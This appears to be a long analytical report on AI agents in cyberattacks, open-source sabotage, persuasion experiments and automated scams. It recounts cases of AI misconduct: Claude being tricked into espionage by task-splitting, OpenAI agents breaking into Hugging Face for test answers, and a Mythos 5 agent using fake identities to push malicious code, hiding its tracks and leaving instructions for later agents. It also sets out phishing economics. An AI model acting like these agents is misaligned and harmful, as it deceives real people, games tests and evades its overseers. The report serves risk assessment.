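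### Attacks on real organisations

Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in September 2025 and attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them. People chose the targets, and Claude then did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, including reconnaissance, exploits, password collection and the sorting of stolen data.

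The human operators mainly made decisions, approving the move from looking to attacking, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of what to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, building an exploit and using it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The 80% to 90% is Anthropic's own estimate, and it measures effort, not how much of the campaign would have happened without people. The operation may depend on a judgement that takes a person only ten minutes.

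The operators had to check everything because Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work or "discoveries" that were already public. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The operators also had to trick Claude into taking part, by posing as employees of security firms and splitting the attack into tasks that looked innocent one at a time. They relied almost entirely on standard, freely available tools.

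A year later, some attackers had dropped the approvals. In September 2026, Google's threat researchers had still not seen an attack that was autonomous from start to finish, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. Attackers were moving quickly in that direction, though. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a campaign from earlier in 2026 in which attackers used agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of credentials in under six hours.

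Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first fully automated attack on 16 November. The group attributed the attack to Russian speakers because of comments in the code. The attackers' system, which the group named exploit_agent, connects several AI agents. It watches for security updates to widely used software, infers the flaw each one fixes, writes an exploit and runs it without human approval. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

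Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes this as an attack "from start to finish". The words he quotes from Google cover finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which are the first two stages, so whether the description is accurate depends on what counts as the end of an attack. The investigators also found scripts for exploring a network from inside and for guessing passwords. A website is a much easier target than the research network in Zero Energy.

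The attack was also conspicuous because, according to Otto, the tools favor speed over stealth and leave obvious traces for investigators. That matters little to an attacker trying to break into as many unpatched websites as possible before their owners install the update, since being caught on one site doesn't stop the attacker from breaking into others. It would matter a great deal to a spy who needs to stay in one network for months, or to an AI trying to gain power without alarming anyone.

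Government agencies have since described similar attacks. Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents in November, four of them successful, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Two of the four hit critical infrastructure operators but caused no major disruption. The Swiss agency said that the agents switch methods when defences respond, and Italy's agency said that agents had broken into many systems within a few hours. The true success rate is probably lower than four in five, because the victims came forward voluntarily, and an organisation that repelled an attack may never have known that an agent was behind it.

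An agent can also attack a real organisation without being told to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a hacking test, though the disclosed damage was limited, according to *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

### The doubters' case

Many of the doubts began with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered so dangerous that it launched a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Some security experts thought this was exaggerated. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Bruce Schneier, one of the best known, called it a marketing stunt. The main dispute was whether older models could already do most of the same things.

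*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence and reaches different conclusions about exploiting weaknesses and finding them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well models build exploits, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

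The evidence on finding weaknesses was more ambiguous. Among 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise could be an effect of Mythos Preview's abilities, or the organisations may have searched harder because Anthropic's programme offered up to $100 million of free use. The start-up AISLE said that some small, openly available models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had publicised. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding weaknesses, but that earlier models had been good too, and that the clearest gains were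 fewer false alarms and better judgement of which weaknesses mattered.

These are good reasons to doubt that one model was a major advance, but they cast much less doubt on the danger of agents. If small, open models could already spot the same vulnerabilities, the ability was more widespread than Anthropic suggested.

Doubters can also point to the many AI-written exploits that don't work. After the makers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed two serious flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. According to Otto, most didn't work, and AI had probably written them. Like the fabricated passwords in the espionage campaign, this is evidence that language models often produce code that only looks like an attack. But exploits are easy to check on a test machine, and an agent that can run its own tests can discard the failures. The share of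 exploits that work is therefore a poor guide to how many working ones an attacker ends up with. Google also counted 22 vulnerabilities in August 2026 that attackers had used before the software's makers knew of them, up from an average of eight a month in 2025, though the count doesn't show how many involved AI.

In early 2026, the strongest doubt was that the test networks had weak security and a planted attack route. Zero Energy has largely resolved both concerns. It also partly rebuts the claim that newer models improve little on older ones, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on a network that its successors always beat.

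Doubters can still fairly say that no result from these ranges shows an agent beating an alert security team. How much protection this offers in practice depends on how many organisations have such a team. In 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had its own specialists carry out test attacks on two operators of critical infrastructure. They gained deep control of both networks, and only one operator's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). Two organisations are a tiny sample, but they suggest that networks where nobody responds to an attack also exist outside the laboratory.

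### Sabotage through shared code

Once an intruder controls a network, sabotaging it takes little further skill, since deleting data is easier than finding it. A supply-chain attack, in which one change to shared software reaches everyone who installs it, can do more damage and may not require breaking in. Most programs depend on components that other people maintain, often volunteers who work in public and accept changes from strangers. The saboteur has to write a change that does something useful and hides something harmful, then get a maintainer to approve it. Both tasks are done in text and require knowledge of the code and the people who review it, but not of how objects move.

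The best-known case is the attack on XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of the Linux operating system. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed helpful changes to the project. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that its lone maintainer was too slow and pressed him to share control, and Jia Tan eventually became a co-maintainer. In early 2024 Jia Tan added a hidden back door that could have let its creator into a huge number of servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it by chance a few weeks later, when he noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long. By then the back door had reached only test versions of major Linux systems. Jia Tan's work consisted of code, emails and comments on a public website, which are all things a language model can produce, although the attack did not need AI.

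In July 2026 an agent tried something similar. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents from seven models tried to solve a cyber range. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, most as part of one agent's sustained effort.

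That agent chose a real open-source project and tried to add malicious code to it. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent people files and messages meant to get them or their AI coding assistants to run malicious code. The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who suspected one of the files opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm.

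Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It was trying to solve the range, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions had led agents to believe that there was no legitimate solution. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because some agents acted this way even when they had what they needed. AISI can't say when the agent understood that the people were real. A model that believes it is in a simulation might, like a person, do things it would not otherwise do, but the maintainer would have faced the same malicious code either way.

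The agent repeated much of what Jia Tan had done, but it made its whole attempt within four days, while Jia Tan spent more than two years earning trust. The agent may have failed partly because it rushed. It is unclear whether today's agents could keep up a helpful false identity for years, but they might get around their short running times by handing work to later agents. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them.

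AISI said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. Maintainers are less likely to stop sabotage when they are tired, flattered or in a hurry, or when they leave the reviewing to an AI assistant that hidden instructions can mislead. The success of this kind of sabotage therefore depends at least as much on an agent's skill at judging and influencing people as on its skill at writing code.

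## How well do language models understand people, and does that make them persuasive?

Language models are good at predicting how groups of people will respond, but much worse at predicting how one particular person will. In text conversations they still change more minds than champion debaters or professional fundraisers do, mostly because they can fit many more claims into the same few minutes. Most of the effect fades within months, and nearly all the evidence comes from conversations with paid research participants.

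### What text teaches about minds

Text records a great deal about how people think, though little about how objects move, which is the basis of LeCun's complaint. People write down what they believe, what they want, whom they resent and how they tried to persuade someone. Novels explain their characters' motives. Discussion forums preserve arguments with the replies they provoked, so they pair an action with the next state, much as a saved terminal session does. A model that learns to predict the next reply will probably learn something about what makes people agree, take offence or change the subject.

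Text also leaves a lot out. Friends don't write down what they both already know, and a message doesn't show the sender's expression or the long silence before it. What people write about themselves often differs from what they do. Some groups write very little, so a model's predictions about them have to rely on what others say. A model trained on text would therefore probably be better at predicting what people in general tend to say than what a particular person will do.

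### Tests of theory of mind

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to work out what another person believes, wants or intends. In the classic test, Sally puts her marble in a basket, someone moves it to a box without her seeing, and the person taking the test must say where she will look for it. As Moore, Cooper and colleagues recount in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), language models learned to answer written versions of this test correctly, but became inconsistent when researchers changed the stories slightly. One reason may be that a model can get the right answer from a rule of thumb, such as "people look for things where they last saw them", without working out what Sally believes. That rule would fail if the box were made of glass, because Sally could see the marble inside.

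Moore and colleagues built a game that is much harder to win by rule of thumb. A persuader has to get a target to choose one of three proposals, for example on AI policy. Each proposal affects three things, such as safety, the speed of development and public trust. The target likes some of these and dislikes others, and knows only some of the proposals' effects. If it learns two particular facts, it will switch to the persuader's proposal, but if it learns everything, it will choose a different one. So the persuader has to find out what the target knows and wants, reveal the right facts and withhold the rest.

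In the first experiment, the target was a simple program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and ignored rhetoric. The persuader was either a person or o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025. When the researchers showed the persuader what the target knew and wanted, o3 won 65% of its games and people won 22%. When the persuader had to ask for this information, o3 won 6%, no better than chance, and people won 29%. In these games, o3 asked fewer questions than people did and disclosed about twice as many facts.

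This failure resembles that of the agents in the company system with hidden rules. o3 could use a description of the other side's state, but it did badly at discovering that state for itself. Moore and colleagues point out that weak planning or poor tracking of information could also explain the result. o3 is also an old model. The agents that took over AISI's Zero Energy network were good at discovering information they hadn't been given, so newer models may well do better at this game.

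### Predicting groups and predicting individuals

The most impressive predictions are about average responses. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments that tested different messages or questions on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 simulate how such samples would answer, then compared the simulated answers across the versions of each experiment to predict the effects. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. An updated version in Nature, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4's training data ended before many of those studies came out, so it can't have remembered their results.

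A correlation of 0.85 means that GPT-4 was mostly right about which messages would work better than others. It doesn't show that GPT-4 got the sizes of the effects right, because a model that predicted twice the true size of every effect would still have a perfect correlation. A persuader, however, mainly needs to know which message works better.

Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, predicted choices instead of averages. They fine-tuned Llama, an openly available language model, on records of what people did in psychology experiments, and called the result Centaur. They then tested it on participants whose choices it had never seen. The score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the choice a person actually made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44 and the original Llama 0.58. Converted back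 into probabilities, that is

e^−0.44 ≈ 0.64 for Centaur, and e^−0.58 ≈ 0.56 for Llama

The improvement is real but modest, and much of what people chose remained unpredictable. These participants had done the same experiments as the people in the training data, so the result is stronger evidence about predicting new people's choices than about predicting choices in new situations.

Language models do worst at predicting individuals. Some researchers build "digital twins" by giving a language model a detailed profile of one real person and having it answer as that person would. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that the full profile barely improved accuracy for individuals. On average, the twins did only as well as a standard statistical model trained on about 75 human answers. They were also too similar to each other, because the underlying model's habits outweighed the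 details of the person. The paper describes them as hyper-rational, almost all-knowing versions of humans.

*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* reports that simulated respondents are unreliable, though sometimes accurate. When the Nature paper came out, Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, cautioned that predicting people's responses is different from understanding people. He is right, but prediction is enough for a campaign choosing which of ten messages to send.

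### How far a conversation moves opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest set of persuasion experiments, later published in Science. In total, 76,977 British adults chatted with one of 19 language models, which tried to bring them round to a position on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation:

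effect = average final agreement after a persuasive chat − average final agreement in the control group

Chats of about nine minutes had an average effect of 9.4 points. The best combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. A conversation worked 41% to 52% better than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

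Votes are harder to move than opinions on policy. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises experiments that Lin and colleagues published in Nature. Shortly before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans each exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, whereas political advertising typically shifts vote choices by less than one. About a third of the increase remained a month later. The effect was larger among people who had opposed the candidate. It was more than 10 points in Massachusetts for a ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, which was probably a newer question for most voters.

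Chatbots have outperformed ordinary campaign material in more recent tests but not in earlier ones. In two experiments with 10,417 people, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots running on two Claude models from 2024 and early 2025 were about as persuasive as real campaign videos, both immediately and, in the first experiment, five weeks later. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that seven newer models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, though on only two issues. The newer models were much more effective when they argued for the Democratic position than for the Republican one.

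### Against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) contains the toughest comparison with people. Its main experiments used ten British policy questions, 0-to-100 ratings and a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters chose the issues, and the researchers paid them to prepare for about eight hours.

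| Human persuaders | Average effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers, typically with about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

No individual matched the AI either. Among the laypeople and debaters, the most persuasive person had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Of the people who initially opposed the position being argued, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

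The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters practised against it, reread their old conversations and saw what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could have been chance.

Slowing the AI down worked much better. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word message, whereas the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Speed therefore explains the AI's lead but not its whole ability, since the slowed AI was still about as good as a coached elite debater.

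### Modelling the person or supplying more claims?

Giving models information about a listener has added little to their persuasiveness in experiments, which suggests that they don't persuade mainly by working out what the listener is thinking. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of supplying this information, including training on people's age, party, political views and own explanations of what they thought. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. Earlier, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that messages GPT-4 had tailored to the reader did no better than generic ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear improvement over a generic message, whether from tailoring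 it or from letting people respond.

Models tend to be more persuasive when they make more checkable claims. In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models one of eight sets of instructions. Telling them to provide facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling them only to be as persuasive as they could. Appealing to the listener's moral values, or asking questions and listening, did worse than that basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. In the debater experiments, the unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were.

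This is a correlation, and the number of claims may partly be a proxy for something else. Slowing the AI also made people enjoy the conversation less and feel less understood, although their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell nearly twice as much. Even if making more claims does persuade people, Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument a listener cares about, or people might just take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

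The personalisation results are also weaker evidence than they seem. A model without a profile can still learn about people from what they type, so these tests measure only what the profile adds. Facts such as age and party may also be the wrong ones to provide. In their last experiment, Moore and colleagues had o3 argue with real people about those people's own preferences. It won 43% of games when it had to find out what they wanted and 94% when it could see their answers to a few relevant survey questions. That suggests that the right information about a person can matter a great deal. But the 94% figure comes from only 18 games, and the difference is no longer statistically significant when the researchers include games they had excluded. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that most scholars believe tailored messages are effective, and that campaigners have mainly lacked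 the means to profile people and write for each of them, a limit that language models may remove.

Moore and colleagues' main result supports the claims explanation more strongly. o3 had almost never persuaded the simple program when it wasn't told the program's preferences, yet it did at least as well as human persuaders when the targets were people. Against people playing an assigned role, o3 won 51% of games and human persuaders won 34%. Against people acting on their own preferences, o3 won 43% and human persuaders won 37%. Both gaps are small enough to be chance, and these two experiments were small because the researchers discarded more than half of the games. Against people with their own preferences, o3 stated about five facts per game but asked only 0.6 questions about what they knew or wanted. People are easier to persuade than the program because they volunteer what they care about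 and often go along with a suggestion that has no downside for them.

One method does look like a model of the listener. For the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how a person's opinion would change after each possible reply. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This comes close to LeCun's recipe for planning, applied to a conversation. The method increased the persuasive effect of openly available models by 2.3 points, but that of leading commercial models by only about 0.6. It made a small open model about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model, so safeguards on the big commercial models can't prevent this kind of use.

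A deep understanding of a stranger seems mostly unnecessary for shifting their opinion on a policy. It probably matters more when the person is wary, has something to hide or stands to lose from agreeing, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Claims that aren't true

Checking claims does little to help a model that persuades by making many of them. In the 2025 experiments, an automated fact-checker that the researchers had validated against professionals rated 81% of the AI's claims as accurate, but accuracy fell where persuasion rose. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

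False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. In the debater experiments, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was wrong (a correlation of 0.05). Listeners therefore provide almost no check on accuracy, so it has to come from whoever trains and runs the model. The same speed could leave people better informed if the claims were true, and some of the models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested were more accurate than the human persuaders.

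### From opinions to actions

Rating an opinion on a slider doesn't commit people to anything, so in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions. Signing meant going to another website and entering a name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a chat of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one and 19.7 in the other.

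The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across conditions, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other. Telling the model to supply information about the issue changed opinions most but was the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still added 16 points. The best strategy for signatures, which let the model mix all the others, added almost 24. The AI changed opinions mostly among people who had disagreed, and got signatures mostly from people who already agreed. The evidence that claims drive persuasion covers only changing opinions, which is a different skill from getting supporters to act.

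The result was similar for donations. In the last of the debater experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve, a strategy that had also worked for petitions.

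Signing a petition takes a minute, and the researchers provided the pound, so these results don't show that an AI could persuade someone to break the law, hand over their savings or do physical work for it.

### Outside a paid survey

An obvious weakness of these experiments is that researchers paid participants for their attention, while real voters can close the chat. Participants in the Lin experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, and they weren't receiving messages for the other side at the same time. The human persuaders in the debater experiments were strangers typing into a chat window that blocked pasting, so a trusted friend or someone talking face to face might do better against the AI.

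To test how hard it is to get people's attention, Chen and colleagues spent about $200 on Facebook-style advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot and got 55 conversations. Offering a dollar helped, but of the 8,253 people who saw the second advertisement, only 73 wrote at least two messages. They estimated that the same campaign, aimed at 130 million American adults, would win about 57,000 votes.

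They also estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 for each voter it persuades, against $100 for video advertisements. That comparison is fragile. It assumes that advertisements work only 1% as well in real life as in an experiment, the lowest guess from 12 experts, while chatbots keep their full effect. The median expert guessed 14%. With that figure, and the same price of five cents per view, the cost of an advertisement works out as

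$0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.14) ≈ $7 per persuaded voter

On that assumption, the chatbots of 2025 were a much more expensive way to win votes than advertising.

Distrust may also make models less persuasive, but only in some cases. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive to those who saw it as partisan. Simply knowing that the speaker is an AI seems to make little difference. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a human.

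The effects also fade, as Hackenburg and colleagues found when they followed up with people from the debater experiments after five to ten months. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had vanished for both. The remaining 1.9 points is still notable after a single conversation of about 14 minutes, and it is hard to explain as people telling the researchers what the researchers wanted to hear.

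### What influence over a whole society would take

A rough calculation shows what stands between these experiments and mass influence:

lasting shift in average opinion = share of people reached × shift per conversation × share of the shift that lasts

If a tenth of all adults had one conversation like those in the debater experiments, average opinion would move by about 1.3 points that day, and about 0.2 points of that shift would remain after ten months. This could decide a very close referendum, but it falls far short of controlling what a society believes. The estimate doesn't account for anyone arguing back.

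Reach and repetition could change this calculation far more than a better debater would. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so whoever controls a popular chatbot doesn't have to buy anyone's attention. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or soon level off, because the experiments measured only one or a few chats per issue. If they do add up, a slight and consistent slant in a chatbot that people consult every day could matter more than any campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that when both sides of a contest have equally good AI, the advantage goes to the companies that supply it, because they decide which positions their models will argue for.

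A model that pursued its own aims from inside such a product would have the same reach. But a slant across millions of conversations is hard to hide, since any user can save a transcript and researchers can ask the model the same question thousands of times. The most effective kind of mass persuasion would therefore also be among the easiest to discover, unless most people relied on the same models to check.

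Much of the danger from persuasion, though, requires convincing only a few people. An agent that wants malicious code in a popular program has to convince one maintainer, and an AI that wants to escape scrutiny has to convince the few people who audit it. In such cases it matters much less how many people the AI can reach or how long the persuasion lasts, because an approval may be impossible to reverse by the time the person has second thoughts. On the other hand, these people have reasons to be suspicious and know more about the subject than a survey participant does, and in AISI's incident the maintainer refused.

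## Can an AI agent run a scam from start to finish?

There is no good public evidence that an AI agent has deceived a stranger, taken the money and turned it into usable funds without human help. Agents can do almost everything before the payment, and criminals already use language models for some of that work, but people still handle the money. This gives potential victims only limited protection, because a criminal can find people to do that part. It is a bigger obstacle for an AI acting alone.

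### Six stages

In the persuasion experiments, people were asked for an opinion, a signature or part of a pound that the researchers had given them. A fraudster wants someone's savings or password, and usually needs several stages to get it.

| Stage | What an agent has to know | Automation shown so far |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Who is reachable, has money or access, and might believe a stranger | Software has collected thousands of work addresses, but scam gangs still screen for wealth and loneliness largely by hand |
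| Researching them | Which public facts belong to this person and matter to them | Complete, for a few cents a person |
| First contact | What message this person might plausibly receive | Complete, in a field trial at a university |
| Building trust | How to keep up a friendship, remember details and explain away mistakes | A week of text chat with 22 volunteers |
| Getting the payment or password | When to ask, how to answer doubts, how to use a bank's website | Role-played phone calls and harmless requests |
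| Turning the proceeds into usable money | Which transfers alarm a bank, and whose name is on the account | No public demonstration |

Running a scam takes hardly any physical knowledge, and text covers most of what an agent needs to know. The last stage is an exception, because banks don't publish their rules for stopping transfers.

Some researchers have simulated whole scams without any victims. *ScamAgents* (Badhe, 2025) describes an agent that plans a fraudulent call, remembers what the other person has said and adapts when they resist. The tests used text transcripts and a simulated user, so they showed that a model can keep up a scam conversation despite its safeguards but did not measure how many people would fall for it. *VirtualCrime* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had eight models attempt mostly physical crimes in a text-based world, and found that their most sophisticated behaviour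 was deceiving people and coordinating accomplices, not technical skill.

### Emails written for one person

A phishing message is meant to trick its reader into clicking a harmful link or giving up a password. A spear phishing message is written for one particular target, which used to take a skilled person's time.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI tool that looked up each target online, wrote a profile and sent a tailored email. The study recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and randomly assigned them to four groups. Of those who got an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for the AI's emails, and 56% when a person could correct the AI's work. The tool's profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases.

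This result is weaker evidence that AI matches experts than it looks. Each group had only about 25 people, so the AI's result is consistent with a true click rate from about 35% to 73%. The experts wrote a single email for their whole group, so the trial didn't compare the AI with a person who had researched each target. The participants had also told the researchers their university and field, and were expecting targeted marketing emails. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same click rates.

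A much larger trial found weaker results for the AI. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to 7,741 staff of a German university as part of its regular phishing training. For staff with a public presence online, software searched the web for their email address, and small, openly available models then wrote a profile and a tailored email. Of the 3,310 people who were sent a tailored email, 10.0% clicked, compared with about 4% for generic emails, whether a person or a model had written them. A senior researcher also wrote 100 tailored emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each, and 24.2% of the recipients clicked.

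Czybik and colleagues conclude that tailoring by AI almost triples the click rate. That probably overstates the effect, because most of the generic emails went to staff with no public online presence, who may differ from staff with one. Among staff with an online presence, the click rate for generic emails was between 3.3% and 7.6%, depending on the group, so tailoring may have come closer to doubling the rate. But the university had warned everyone a week earlier, and a stronger model would presumably have written better emails.

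Staff with the longest profiles were the least likely to click, perhaps because they were more careful. Czybik and colleagues also found that long profiles led the models to paraphrase and drift off topic, so the emails included fewer personal details. Similarly, a detailed profile barely improved the "digital twins". In both cases, the models had plenty of facts about a person but didn't pick out the ones that mattered.

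Tailoring probably works by lowering suspicion. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked people to rate AI-written emails, and they found the more personal ones less suspicious (a correlation of −0.49). Some people click even on untailored emails. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and 12 clicked at least once. That is 11% of the volunteers but only about 4.5% of the emails, close to the click rate for generic emails at the German university.

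### Which targets become worth the trouble?

A click isn't a theft. Whether a message is worth sending depends on what happens afterwards:

expected profit per message = click rate × share of clicks that lead to a payment × loss per victim − cost of the message

The click rates below, including 6% for a generic email sent to someone with a public presence, come from the German trial, as does the three-cent cost of an AI-tailored email. The other inputs are invented for illustration: 2% of clicks lead to a payment, a generic email costs a tenth of a cent, and a fraudster's time is worth $12 an hour, so seven minutes cost $1.40.

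| Loss per victim | Generic email | Tailored by AI | Tailored by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0.02 | $0.01 | −$1.30 |
| $200 | $0.24 | $0.37 | −$0.44 |
| $2,000 | $2.40 | $3.97 | $8.20 |

Without AI, tailoring a message is more profitable than sending a generic one only if the fraudster expects to take more than about $390 from each victim. With AI, the threshold falls to about $36. Cheaper tailoring therefore matters most for people with modest amounts to lose, who used to get only crude bulk messages. Above about $490, a skilled person still earns more per message than AI, but that advantage would disappear if a model learned to write as well as the researcher did.

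Changing the invented 2% would scale both thresholds by the same factor. If only 0.5% of clicks led to a payment, each threshold would be four times as high, but AI would still make tailoring worthwhile for victims with about a tenth as much to lose.

In a 2024 paper, Heiding and colleagues made a similar estimate using an average loss of $136. They found no credible figure for the share of clicks that lead to a payment, so they borrowed rates from legitimate online marketing. At the median rate of 2.35%, and with the fraudster's time valued at an average Russian wage, emails written by human experts lost about $2 an hour, while fully automated ones made about $95. They estimated that building the tool would cost about $16,000, which the fraudster could earn back by targeting about 2,900 people at the highest borrowed rate or about 54,000 at the lowest. They warn that they probably overestimate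 the profits, because they left out the work of turning a click into money.

### Phone calls

Scam calls used to need a human caller. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) connected a GPT-4 model to speech software and had it phone 240 people playing employees of a fictional company. The model got sensitive information from 52% of them. The rate was 77% among people given no warning about such calls and 33% among those given the strongest warning. Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16. But the information was made up, so participants had nothing to lose by revealing it.

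Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, in which 4,100 American adults heard recordings or read transcripts of scam calls. These participants were judging someone else's call, which is easier than thinking clearly during your own. The summary *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* reports that, according to the researchers' economic analysis, voice scams are already profitable with several of the models.

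The best predictor of whether participants would comply was how persuasive the caller seemed, regardless of whether they thought it was a person or an AI. Learning to recognise AI voices may therefore be a poor defence, and people are bad at it anyway. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 short scam clips to 22 listeners, who correctly identified the speaker as human or AI only 37.5% of the time. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. The test used only two AI voices and two human ones, so the score may reflect those four voices more than voices in general.

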